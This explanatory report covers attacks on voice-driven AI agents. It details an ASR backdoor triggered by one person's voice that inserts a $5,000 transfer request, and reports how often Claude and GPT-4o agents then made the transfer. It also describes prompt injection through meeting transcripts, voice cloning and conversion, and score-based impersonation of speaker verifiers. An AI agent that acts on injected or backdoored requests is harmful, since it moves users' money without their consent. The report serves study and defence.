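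There also seems to be no confirmed case of someone using a transcript to inject instructions into a real user's agent. The nearest example is a YouTuber known as f4mi, who wanted to stop other channels from using AI to copy her videos. According to PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos*, she filled her subtitles with invisible text adapted from old books. Tools that relied on the subtitles produced nonsense, while tools that transcribed the sound were unaffected. She supplied false material but no instructions. Companies have tried to inject instructions into real users' AI assistants through links instead. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, telling the assistants to favour those companies' products.

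Meeting participants may not need technical methods to influence an AI notetaker. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) predicts that people will phrase their remarks so that AI notetakers include them, for instance by using the summary's usual headings, but it gives no confirmed cases. This practice would be hard to prohibit, since a colleague who says "the key outcome" may just be speaking clearly.

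### A recogniser that reacts to one person

The speech recognisers discussed so far sometimes make mistakes, but nobody has tampered with them. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Imperial College London, studied one with a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone adds during training. The recogniser transcribes most people normally, but when one chosen person speaks, it adds an instruction to the transcript.

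The victim's ordinary voice is the trigger, so the attacker does not have to play a sound or be near the victim. But the attacker must first get the tampered model installed. An insider could do this, or someone who compromised the model's supplier or a later stage of its training.

The researchers built the backdoor in two phases. They first trained the recogniser to distinguish speakers while still transcribing them, then gave it recordings of the target with altered transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. For their main target, the actor Judi Dench, they used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech, and tested the result only on real recordings from other sessions.

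In the simplest version, the recogniser replaced whatever Dench said with a fixed phrase. OpenAI's Whisper-medium did so for 90.2 per cent of her clips and 1.7 per cent of other people's. Nvidia's Parakeet did so for 97.0 per cent of hers and none of the others. Using more real speech (six minutes) raised Whisper's rate by only one point, while leaving out the cloned speech lowered it to 72.6 per cent.

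The backdoor was less reliable for four other actors than for Dench, with activation rates in Whisper-medium of 49.9 to 67.7 per cent. False triggers were also more common among people who sounded like the target. With Naomi Watts as the target, the rate was 10.9 per cent for the 16 most similar voices. These false triggers make the backdoor more likely to be noticed.

For the bank-transfer test, the researchers trained two models to insert a request for a $5,000 transfer when transcribing Dench's speech. Whisper-medium inserted it in 93.2 per cent of her 190 test clips and 1.7 per cent of other people's. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model used here as a recogniser, inserted it in 77.4 per cent of hers and 3.3 per cent of other people's. The researchers then gave the altered transcripts to four agents as the user's message, in a sandbox with no real money. The second and fourth columns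 below show the share of altered transcripts that led to a transfer. The other two columns multiply that share by the insertion rate to estimate how often anything Dench said would have led to a transfer.

| Agent | Transfer after Whisper-medium's insertion (%) | Estimate for all clips (%) | Transfer after Qwen2.5-Omni's insertion (%) | Estimate for all clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3 | 77 | 76.0 | 59 |
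| Claude Sonnet | 70.8 | 66 | 70.8 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 53 | 94.8 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9 | 45 | 48.9 | 38 |

These figures come from at most 32 altered transcripts for each of three training runs. GPT-4o's 57.3 per cent is especially uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 40.7 points. Still, an attacker needs only one transfer, and the victim may speak to the agent many times a day.

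The agents had little basis for flagging the request, because it arrived in the user's own message. Checking the speaker's voice would not have helped, since the victim was speaking to the agent but had not asked for a transfer.

Krčo and colleagues also tried a subtler change, training Whisper-medium to add or remove a "not" in Dench's sentences. This worked in 35.0 per cent of suitable clips. The training also made the recogniser less accurate for everyone, raising its word error rate on one standard test set from 6.7 to 19.7 per cent.

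### Speaker labels

Speaker labels would help Priya. If the transcript labels the price-list sentence as Sam's, the application can apply a fixed rule that only Priya's lines may start an action, without relying on the language model's judgement. Evron and Schneier similarly propose that notetakers tag each remark with its source and weight it by the speaker's role.

Researchers have tested speaker labelling on speech, but mainly for accuracy. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) notes that existing systems mostly stop at producing the labelled transcript, and that reasoning about who said what is largely unexplored. None of these studies measures how many injected instructions the labels would stop. Labels don't protect against the backdoor, because it puts false words under the right speaker's name.

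### Marking transcripts as data

A developer can put the transcript in a marked section of the model's input and tell the model to treat everything there as material, never as instructions. The evidence for this approach comes from text. In an example from *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a model was summarising meeting notes that contained an instruction to reveal its hidden prompt. It declined and offered to summarise the meeting. In another example, a model was translating a text that contained a request for a secret key. The model revealed the key after the attacker added a sentence giving that request priority.

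Meetings pose a further problem because the user often wants the assistant to find requests. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes using a language model to remove any words that would trigger a tool call. Its example is a calendar entry for a client meeting whose description includes a request to email someone. In a meeting transcript, the same filter could delete the action items that the user asked for. Letting the assistant list Sam's request but not carry it out would be safer, but this requires limiting the assistant's actions as well as labeling the text.

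An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses test emails that contain no command to the assistant but claim that the user, a manager or company policy has already approved an action. In a meeting, Sam could do the same by saying that Priya had agreed to share the prices. A meeting assistant should record claims like this, and marking them as data does not make them true.

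Marking transcripts as data does not protect against the backdoor, because the transcript of what someone says to a voice agent is also the user's request. An agent that treated the whole transcript as data could not carry out any requests.

### Comparing two recognisers

An application can run a second recogniser on the same sound and compare the transcripts. This should expose an added request for a bank transfer, because an independent recogniser would not produce a whole extra sentence. It might also reveal a perturbation that works on only one of the recognisers. Krčo and colleagues did not test this defence.

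A missing "not" would be much harder to find. Whisper-medium and Whisper-large already differed on about 11 per cent of the words in the researchers' recordings, or roughly two words in a sentence of twenty, so one more difference would not stand out. The recognisers also need to come from different sources, since two copies of the same tampered model could both produce the false sentence.

For videos, the application can compare the supplied captions with a new transcript of the audio. f4mi's experience is informal evidence that this would work, because tools that transcribed the audio of her videos did not pick up the hidden text. The comparison cannot detect Sam's instructions, because those words are in the recording itself.

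### Checking where a model came from

A developer can compare a downloaded model's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the file after publication. This check would not detect tampering by an insider at the publisher, because the listed fingerprint would match the tampered file. Accuracy tests may help, but not reliably. The fixed-phrase backdoor raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on one test set from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent, but Parakeet's rose only from 9.2 to 10.3 per cent.

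Krčo and colleagues tested two other defences on speech. The first was to disguise each speaker's voice before transcription. With Dev Patel as the target, the milder of two disguising methods lowered Whisper-medium's activation rate to 7.3 per cent. When they included disguised recordings in the attacker's training data, the rate rose back to 74.0 per cent.

The second was further training on clean recordings, which worked better. It cut activation in Whisper-medium to 2.3 per cent or less, even without any recordings of the target. It was less dependable for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which still reacted to 45.7 per cent of Naomi Watts's clips after training on one clean collection, down from 50.9 per cent before. Only training that included correctly transcribed recordings of Watts removed the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the target wouldn't know whose recordings to include.

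## Cloning and replaying a user's voice

Speaker labels protect Priya only if nobody else can sound like her. Software that recognises her voice will probably also label a good imitation as Priya, which gives the impostor her permissions.

An attacker can produce a user's voice in three ways. A replay attack plays back a recording of the user. Voice cloning turns text into new speech that sounds like the user, and voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the user's. The attacker needs none of these methods if the device accepts commands from anyone in the room.

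### Replay

A replay attack requires only a recording and a loudspeaker or phone to play it. The voice really is Priya's, so a check that only compares voices is likely to accept it. Detecting the loudspeaker requires a separate check. However, the attacker can play only what she has been recorded saying. A voicemail in which she says "yes, go ahead" could answer an agent's request for confirmation, but the attacker couldn't use it to name a product she never mentioned or to answer an unexpected question.

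Fixed phrases make replay easier. Centrelink, the Australian welfare programme, lets callers register a "voiceprint", a stored summary of their voice that its phone line can use to recognise them. According to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, callers register by repeating one set sentence three times. If a phone line asks for the same sentence on every later call, one good recording may be enough to pass the check. Asking for a new sentence each time would stop that attack but not a cloned voice.

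### From a sample to a new sentence

*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of ZONOS3-Mini, a voice-cloning model from the company Zyphra. First, an encoder reduces a sample of the person's speech to a speaker embedding of 192 numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar numbers to different clips of the same person, so the embedding keeps what is constant in a voice and drops most of the rest. The embedding takes up only 768 bytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

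Next, a generator produces the speech in short frames, 15 for each second. Let w be the text, v the embedding and a₁ to a_T the frames. The generator works out the probability of the whole utterance one frame at a time:

p(a₁, …, a_T | w, v) = p(a₁ | w, v) × p(a₂ | a₁, w, v) × … × p(a_T | a₁, …, a_(T−1), w, v)

Each new frame depends on the text, the voice and the frames before it. Because w and v are separate inputs, an attacker can combine Priya's voice with any sentence. A frame consists of ten codes, each picked from 4,096 possibilities (12 bits). At 15 frames per second, a second of speech needs 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits. A decoder then turns the codes into sound.

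Some systems can also give the generator the sample itself, which it continues in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text. The Qwen Team (2026) offers both methods and finds, in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, that continuing the sample keeps more of the person's rhythm and intonation. This method can also copy the recording's faults. Clark and colleagues used a separate speaker model to score how alike two recordings sound, on a scale up to 100. When the samples were everyday recordings, clones scored 77.3 if the generator received the embedding and 58.1 if it received the sample.

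Across all the test sets, clones from embeddings scored 81.2 for similarity to their samples, while other genuine recordings of the same people scored 73.8. The clones' advantage came entirely from clean, read speech. In everyday recordings, the real people scored slightly higher, 79.3 to the clones' 77.3. The comparison is also slightly biased toward the clones, because Clark and colleagues used the speaker model that produced these scores to reward the generator late in its training, though the clones already scored 79.8 before that.

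A bank is unlikely to hold the same sample as the attacker, so it would probably compare the clone with a different recording. An earlier version of the model scored 58.0 for likeness to the sample and 52.2 for likeness to a different recording of the same person, so some of the likeness is to the recording rather than the person.

### Sample length and speed

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, about the length of a voicemail greeting. Systems that are trained on each new voice need more speech. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists open systems of this kind that need between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of speech, and between ten minutes and two hours of training. Many people have published that much speech in podcasts or on social media.

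Speech generation is fast enough for conversation. The smaller version of Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds, or 299 when it handles six requests at once. ZONOS3-Mini takes 85 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, less than 450 on a MacBook Air and less than 800 on a Pixel 9 phone. All of these set-ups generate speech at least as fast as it plays.

A cloned voice can say any sentence, but the attacker has to supply the text. An attacker who types the answers will leave long pauses after unexpected questions. A language model could write them faster, and *VoXtream2* (2026) describes some speech generators that start speaking before the full text is available. But if the agent asks for the amount of Priya's last payment, neither a faster reply nor her cloned voice will help an attacker who doesn't know it.

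### Live conversion

With live voice conversion, the attacker talks and software makes their voice sound like the target's. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first computes a speaker embedding and a detailed record of frequencies over time from a sample of the target's voice. During the call, it encodes the attacker's speech piece by piece, shifts the result towards the target's voice and turns it back into sound, keeping the attacker's words the same. Both the embedding and the frequency record help. In a test on Chinese speech, removing the embedding lowered similarity to the target from 0.72 to 0.61.

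To learn this, the system needed examples of the same sentence in two voices. Such recordings are rare, so Zheng and colleagues used an older conversion model to generate about 20,000 hours of them.

The delay has four parts:

120 + 20 + 100 + 58 = 298 milliseconds

The system waits for a 120-millisecond piece of speech, then another 20 milliseconds to smooth the join with the next piece and 100 more for context. Processing each piece takes 58 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, which is less than the length of the piece, so the system doesn't fall behind during a long call. The phone network would add its own delay, but an agent is unlikely to treat a pause of a third of a second as suspicious. With OpenAI's sample settings, an agent waits half a second to decide that a user has stopped talking.

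Fifteen listeners rated the converted English speech 3.98 out of 5 for likeness to the target voice. A speech recogniser got 3.1 per cent of the converted English words wrong, compared with 2.0 per cent of the originals, so an agent would understand nearly everything. Voice conversion suits calls with many follow-up questions because the person speaking can improvise, but it occupies that person for the whole call, while one computer could run many cloned voices at once.

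### What listeners can tell

People's ability to spot a cloned voice matters when a voice agent passes a call to staff, or when someone else is in the room. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They recognised generated speech about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and mistook about a third of the real voices for generated ones.

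*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger study from November 2026, collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59 per cent of responses, but they accepted only 69 per cent of the pairs in which both recordings were real. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next, so the 59 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that people have become harder to fool.

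| Study | Clone and real voice judged the same person (%) | Two real recordings of one person judged the same (%) | Two different people judged the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | 83 | 100 | 11 |
| Tang and Groh (all responses) | 59 | 69 | 26 |

A fairer comparison measures how much of the gap between a stranger's score and the real person's score a clone closes. For Barrington and colleagues, this is (83 − 11) / (100 − 11), or about 81 per cent. For Tang and Groh, it is (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or about 77 per cent. The two studies used different cloning services and different kinds of recordings, so the small difference between these figures means little. In both studies, clones were convincing but a little less so than the real person.

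Listeners have more trouble telling whether a voice is generated at all. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that people labelled 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real voices as human. When the researchers added voices that were more obviously artificial, the figures rose to 70 and 72 per cent. Neither difference between clones and real voices was statistically significant. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the task harder than on an ordinary call.

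In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 listeners to classify clips of scripts modelled on phone scams as human or AI-generated. The listeners got only 37.5 per cent right, which is worse than guessing. This result deserves little weight, because the clips contained only two generated and two human voices, and the generated ones were stock voices, not clones of particular people. Bhatti and colleagues also report a value close to zero for listeners' ability to tell the two apart, but accuracy so far below 50 per cent should have given a clearly negative value.

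Most of the studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that people detect voice deepfakes with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy. Knowing the speaker doesn't always help. In one of the studies, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37 per cent of cases. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), a large earlier experiment found that experience with information technology didn't help either, though native speakers did better and older people did worse.

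Automated checks may accept some cloned voices that a person would reject. Tang and Groh compared their listeners with eleven speech models that score how alike two voices are. For every model, when a pair that included generated speech scored high, listeners judged the voices to be the same person's less often than the results for real recordings predicted. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, between 43 and 83 per cent of generated clips passed a speaker verification model, depending on how the researchers had made them.

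### Tests on telephone lines

In early 2023 three journalists used clones of their own voices to get past automated checks. Joseph Cox of Vice got into his Lloyds Bank account after uploading five minutes of speech to a free ElevenLabs service, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A Guardian Australia journalist got into his Centrelink account with a clone and his customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. That clone needed four minutes of audio. Cyber Daily reported that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office customers had used the voiceprint service. In April, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal used a clone to pass her bank's voice check and fool her family, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives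 Family* (2023), a machine-written summary.

These tests show that the checks could fail, but they don't show how often. Each involved one person with plenty of clean recordings and legitimate access to the account. A thief would also have had to find the Centrelink customer's reference number. The tests are more than three years old, and both cloning and the checks may have changed since.

The phone lines were also simpler than today's voice agents, and none of the reports describes a language model choosing tool calls. But a caller who passed the voice check could do more than listen to a balance. Services Australia's *Making it easier to call us* explains that customers whose voice the line recognises can complete several transactions without talking to staff. A voice agent that accepts a voiceprint as proof of identity would create the same risk across a wider range of actions.

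At the time, calls handled by staff seemed safer than automated ones, because a caller using a cloned voice would have struggled to give good answers in real time. The Guardian's report, as reposted by CISO2CISO, said that Centrelink's automated line used the voiceprint instead of a password, while the tax office and Bank Australia used it during conversations with employees. The report also warned that the technology was improving. Live voice conversion now adds only about 0.3 seconds of delay, so answering in real time is largely no longer a difficulty.

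In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that its maker earned $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The call shows that cloning was cheap and easy to obtain, but not whether an agent would accept the voice, because the call targeted people and didn't have to pass any automated check.

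### Safeguards at the source

A cloning service can ask customers to declare that they have the speaker's permission, but dishonest customers can lie. A stronger check is to ask the speaker to read out a sentence that the service has just chosen, then compare that voice with the uploaded sample. However, an attacker who already has a clone from another system could use it to read the sentence, just as they could use it on a bank's phone line.

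The listening studies offer indirect evidence that some cloning services did not require speakers to take part. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people through ElevenLabs, and Lavan and colleagues cloned 40 more from a public database of recordings. Tang and Groh cloned the voices of 100 celebrities through another company, Cartesia, using interviews and podcasts from YouTube. In all 360 cases, the researchers supplied the recordings themselves, which a service that required each speaker's participation would presumably have blocked.

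These tests did not examine the services' consent checks. An ethics board had approved the celebrity study, and the services may have accepted the researchers' word that they had permission. But a dishonest customer could give the same assurance, and a commercial service cloned Biden's voice without his consent for the Biden call.

Even a strict service can enforce its rules only on its own customers. Zyphra and the Qwen Team have published the weights of their cloning models, and Zheng and colleagues have published those of X-VC, so anyone can run these models without an account or a consent check. They can usually leave out any watermark too.

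An attacker who avoids the commercial services now loses little quality. Clark and colleagues compared systems in four languages, using clean recordings. The open ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1 for similarity, compared with 85.0 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4. With everyday recordings, the open model scored 77.5 and Cartesia's scored 76.4. The smallest version of ZONOS3-Mini is a 0.66-gigabyte file. Consent checks can still deter people who would only use a convenient website, but they have no effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

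## Checking who is speaking

Anyone can run a good cloning model on their own computer, so most of the defense against impostors has to be in the system that receives the voice. The usual check is speaker verification, which tests whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It works well against people who don't try to sound like the user, but much less well against software designed to imitate the user's voice.

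### From a voice to a decision

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, divide verification into two procedures. During enrolment, the user provides some speech, a neural network turns it into a speaker embedding t, and the system stores t. Later, somebody speaks and claims to be that user. The same network computes an embedding e of the new speech, and the system compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

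similarity(e, t) = (e · t) / (|e| × |t|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow and divides by the arrows' lengths, so that only their directions matter. With just two numbers in each embedding, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same person's recordings point in similar directions. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold.

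A device with several users can compare each voice with every stored one and pick the closest. *PERSIST* (2026) describes a dialogue system that does this and creates a new identity if no stored voice is similar enough. After a match, the system averages the new speech into the stored embedding. This would help it follow gradual changes in a voice, but it would be risky in a security check, because every impostor the system accepted would shift the stored embedding towards their own voice.

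### Moving the threshold

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts it turns away.

Suppose Priya speaks to her agent ten times and scores 0.82, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and, when she has a heavy cold, 0.41. Ten other people each try once, in their normal voices, and score 0.55, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03.

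| Threshold | False rejections (of Priya's 10 attempts) | False acceptances (of the others' 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0 |

The two rates are equal at a threshold of 0.50, so the equal error rate is 10 per cent. This figure is convenient for comparing verifiers, but a product can use any threshold. A bank might prefer 0.60 and accept that Priya will sometimes have to identify herself another way.

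A threshold that suits one set of recordings may fail on another. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, used VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews, to train the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni to judge whether two recordings came from the same person. On new VoxCeleb recordings, the model had an equal error rate of 4.37 per cent, and at its default threshold it accepted about 6 per cent of the pairs from different people. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, its equal error rate was 16.74 per cent, but at the default threshold it accepted 65 per cent of the different-speaker pairs.

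When the researchers asked the question in Chinese, false acceptances at the default threshold rose to 20 per cent, even though the equal error rate on VoxCeleb hardly changed, at 4.50 per cent. The equal error rate did not reflect the rise because researchers calculate it at the threshold that balances false acceptances and false rejections in each test. Developers have to set a product's threshold beforehand.

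### Strangers and clones

Suppose an attacker plays a clone of Priya's voice and it scores 0.68, which passes at all three thresholds in the table. A threshold of 0.69 would stop it but would also reject five of Priya's ten genuine attempts. The false acceptance rate does not measure this risk, because none of the ten other people were trying to sound like her.

A verifier may admit only one stranger in 10,000, but that rate puts no limit on how often it admits cloned voices. Its developers measured how often an ordinary person's voice happens to resemble the user's. Clones are made to resemble the user's voice, so their scores follow a different distribution.

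Hong and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker verification network, at a threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent. They trained three open voice-generation systems on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Each system then produced 20 minutes of speech in each person's voice.

| System | Method | Generated speech accepted (%) | Average similarity |
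|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text to speech | 82.7 | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text to speech | 56.2 | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1 | 0.558 |

Even RVC, the least successful, got through more than 4,000 times as often as the threshold was supposed to allow for strangers.

Raising the threshold would probably not have helped much. Slightly fewer than half of RVC's attempts passed, and slightly more than half of GPT-SoVITS's did. If each tool's scores were spread fairly evenly around their average, the threshold lay between the two averages, 0.558 and 0.598. Hong and colleagues report that two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8, so a threshold high enough to stop most of the Bert-VITS2 clones would also have rejected many real users.

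Hong and colleagues present the result as a weakness of commercial verification, but they trained this verifier themselves, and a bank may have a better one. They also trained it on VoxCeleb and tested it on Mandarin, so a verifier trained mainly on Mandarin might do better. Their attacker had 20 minutes of speech from each victim, far more than a voicemail greeting provides. The percentages may not carry over to other systems, but these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.01 per cent and 43 per cent.

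### Impersonation from scores alone

Hwang and colleagues showed in March 2026 that an attacker may not need any recording of the victim. Their attacker knows only that the victim has enrolled, but can submit speech and see its similarity score. The attacker repeatedly alters the speech, keeping the changes that raise the score, until the verifier accepts the voice.

This is slow if the attacker adjusts the sound directly, because even three seconds of speech contain 48,000 numbers. Hwang and colleagues searched among voices instead. They trained a speech generator to turn speaker embeddings back into speech, so that a small step in the search changed the score fairly predictably. They also tried a shortcut that estimates the victim's embedding from 50 scores and makes a single attempt. The table gives results on five verification models, at the threshold for the equal error rate and at a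 stricter one.

| Method | Average queries (equal-error / stricter threshold) | Success at equal-error threshold (%) | Success at stricter threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the sound directly | 6,300 / 13,600 | 100 | 100 |
| Searching among voices | 300 / 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Estimating from 50 scores | 50 / 50 | 62–92 | 17–60 |

The stricter threshold made the shortcut much less reliable but only slowed the full search. The full search also succeeded every time against two Chinese verification models.

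A service can defend against these attacks by returning only "accepted" or "rejected" and by limiting failed attempts. A lock after five failures would have stopped every attack in the table. However, some cloud services return scores so that customers can set their own thresholds, and an app may receive a score without displaying it. If the check runs on a device the attacker controls, the developer may be unable to hide the score or enforce the limit. Even when the score is hidden, a slower attack may still be possible. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses only the verifier's decisions, though it needs at least 10,000 queries and a recording of the victim.

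The team did not test any commercial service. Major providers restrict such tests, and the researchers asked for permission but did not receive it. The results therefore show what is possible when a service exposes its scores, but not how many services do.

### Whether audio-language models can tell voices apart

An audio-language model receives the user's voice directly, so a developer might hope to do without a separate verifier. In March, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models verify speakers in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*. They gave each model pairs of VoxCeleb recordings and asked it whether the speaker was the same, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. From these scores they calculated an equal error rate, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

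| System | Equal error rate, standard pairs (%) | Equal error rate, harder pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (dedicated verifier) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o audio (preview) | 22.62 | 38.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15 | 47.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37.01 | 45.43 |
| Kimi-Audio | 43.58 | 43.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13 | 44.26 |

The harder pairs never combine a man with a woman. GPT-4o did much worse on them, which suggests that it often relied on sex to tell the speakers in the standard pairs apart. When the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models described a speaker's sex, they were right 91 to 98 per cent of the time, but this doesn't help them tell Priya from her sister.

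The coarse scoring may have made the models look worse than they are, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for their poor results. No model used more than 16 different confidence values, so the researchers could not adjust the threshold finely. In October, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that three open models assigned to "Yes" and "No". The best, Qwen2.5-Omni, still had an equal error rate of 32.03 per cent before they trained it.

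Newer models are not necessarily better at telling speakers apart. *SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, May 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni judged 65.2 per cent of pairs correctly, while the later and larger Qwen3-Omni judged only 54.0 per cent correctly, which is close to guessing. None of these three studies tested GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live, so they don't show how well today's leading voice products distinguish speakers.

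A voice agent also needs to detect if someone else takes over mid-conversation. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five turns by one speaker, sometimes using voice conversion to change the voice in one turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 71.6 per cent of changes to a voice of the opposite sex but only 39.3 per cent of changes to a similar voice. It also reported a change in 26.1 per cent of unaltered conversations.

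The models did much worse when they also received a transcript of what the other people had said. If the conversation made sense, they often failed to detect even a change from a man's voice to a woman's. This is worrying for voice agents, which normally have the earlier conversation in their input. An attacker who hears Priya discussing a supplier could add a request that fits the topic, and the model might rely more on that fit than on the change of voice.

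But the models could detect some differences between voices. When Lee and colleagues asked which of three versions of a turn best matched the speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. ECAPA-TDNN embeddings gave the right answer 99.2 per cent of the time. Part of the models' difficulty may therefore be in setting the threshold for how different two voices must be to count as different people.

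### Giving the model a speaker embedding

A developer can add the missing information by giving the language model a speaker embedding from a dedicated verifier. Thebaud and colleagues kept ECAPA-TDNN unchanged and trained a small connecting layer to convert its embeddings into the form the language model uses for words, along with a small set of extra parameters in the language model. With TinyLLaMA, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, the equal error rate was between 1.03 and 2.20 per cent on three sets of VoxCeleb pairs.

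When the researchers trained only the connecting layer, the error rate on the standard pairs rose from 1.87 to 5.48 per cent. The method was also less dependable than the TinyLLaMA result suggests. With a larger model, Ministral, the equal error rate was 14.76 per cent on the standard pairs and 21.04 per cent on the harder ones, and the researchers could not explain the higher error rates.

Later versions worked well with other models. Nam and colleagues combined embeddings with more detailed features of the sound and reached 96.1 per cent accuracy. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), Xu, Zheng and Harwath left the text model Qwen3.5-9B unchanged, trained only the connecting layer, and reached between 97.40 and 98.36 per cent. Their method could suit a cascade, because the text model receives a summary of the speaker's voice alongside each line of the transcript.

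They also tested whether a model could use this information in conversation. In their benchmark, several people tell a shared agent about their plans, and one of them later asks about their own plans. The model answered 24.21 per cent of the questions correctly with the transcript alone, 70.40 per cent with the embeddings, and 71.88 per cent with perfect speaker labels, so most of the remaining mistakes had little to do with recognising voices.

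A simpler method did almost as well. Separate software grouped similar embeddings and wrote an ordinary speaker label beside each line, and the model scored 69.95 per cent. Its security advantage is that the application also has the labels and can enforce a rule such as accepting instructions only from Priya.

Labelling speakers by voice may also answer an objection by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *VoxPrivacy*. They tested whether nine models would keep one user's secrets from another, and most of the open models did little better than guessing. They argue that the model itself must learn to keep these secrets, because an external permission system would require everyone to register or would separate users' histories too strictly. But software that groups voices can label a person who has never registered, and the agent can still keep a shared history.

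A language model that relies on a speaker verifier's embeddings will probably accept many of the cloned voices that fool the verifier. The tests by Thebaud's, Nam's and Xu's teams compared genuine recordings of different people, not clones. Developers can add a spoofing detector, a separate classifier that looks for signs of generated speech, but it makes errors of its own.

### What consumer assistants use voice recognition for

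Google, Amazon and Apple describe voice recognition mainly as a way to personalise their assistants, but they also use it to control access. Google lists three purposes for its Voice Match feature: telling users apart to give more personalised responses, letting them start a conversation by voice, and recognising their speech better in noisy places. But according to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, an assistant with Voice Match turned on will not give results from the user's email, calendar or photos to a voice it does not recognise. Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match* says Google Assistant treats an unrecognised speaker as a guest.

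Google warns that this protection can fail because a device may mistake another person's voice, or a recording of the user, for the user and give someone else the user's information. An older Google help page said that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view the calendar. Google also offers a Guest Mode that hides personal results. Anyone in the home can turn it off by asking, so it can spare the user embarrassment in front of visitors but does not stop a visitor who wants the information.

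Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* likewise presents voice recognition as personalisation, but it also lists restricting purchases to recognised members of the household as one use. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* says the restriction does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime videos, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay transactions. Users can also set a four-digit spoken code for purchases. According to GearBrain, a technology site, a recognised voice could replace the code. If so, a successful clone would have bypassed both the voice check and the code.

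Apple's HomePod uses voice recognition to choose music and to let people send messages, make calls and check their calendars. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, some requests may also need approval on the user's iPhone. This is safer than relying on voice recognition alone, because someone who has only a cloned voice cannot approve the request. Apple does not list which requests need approval.

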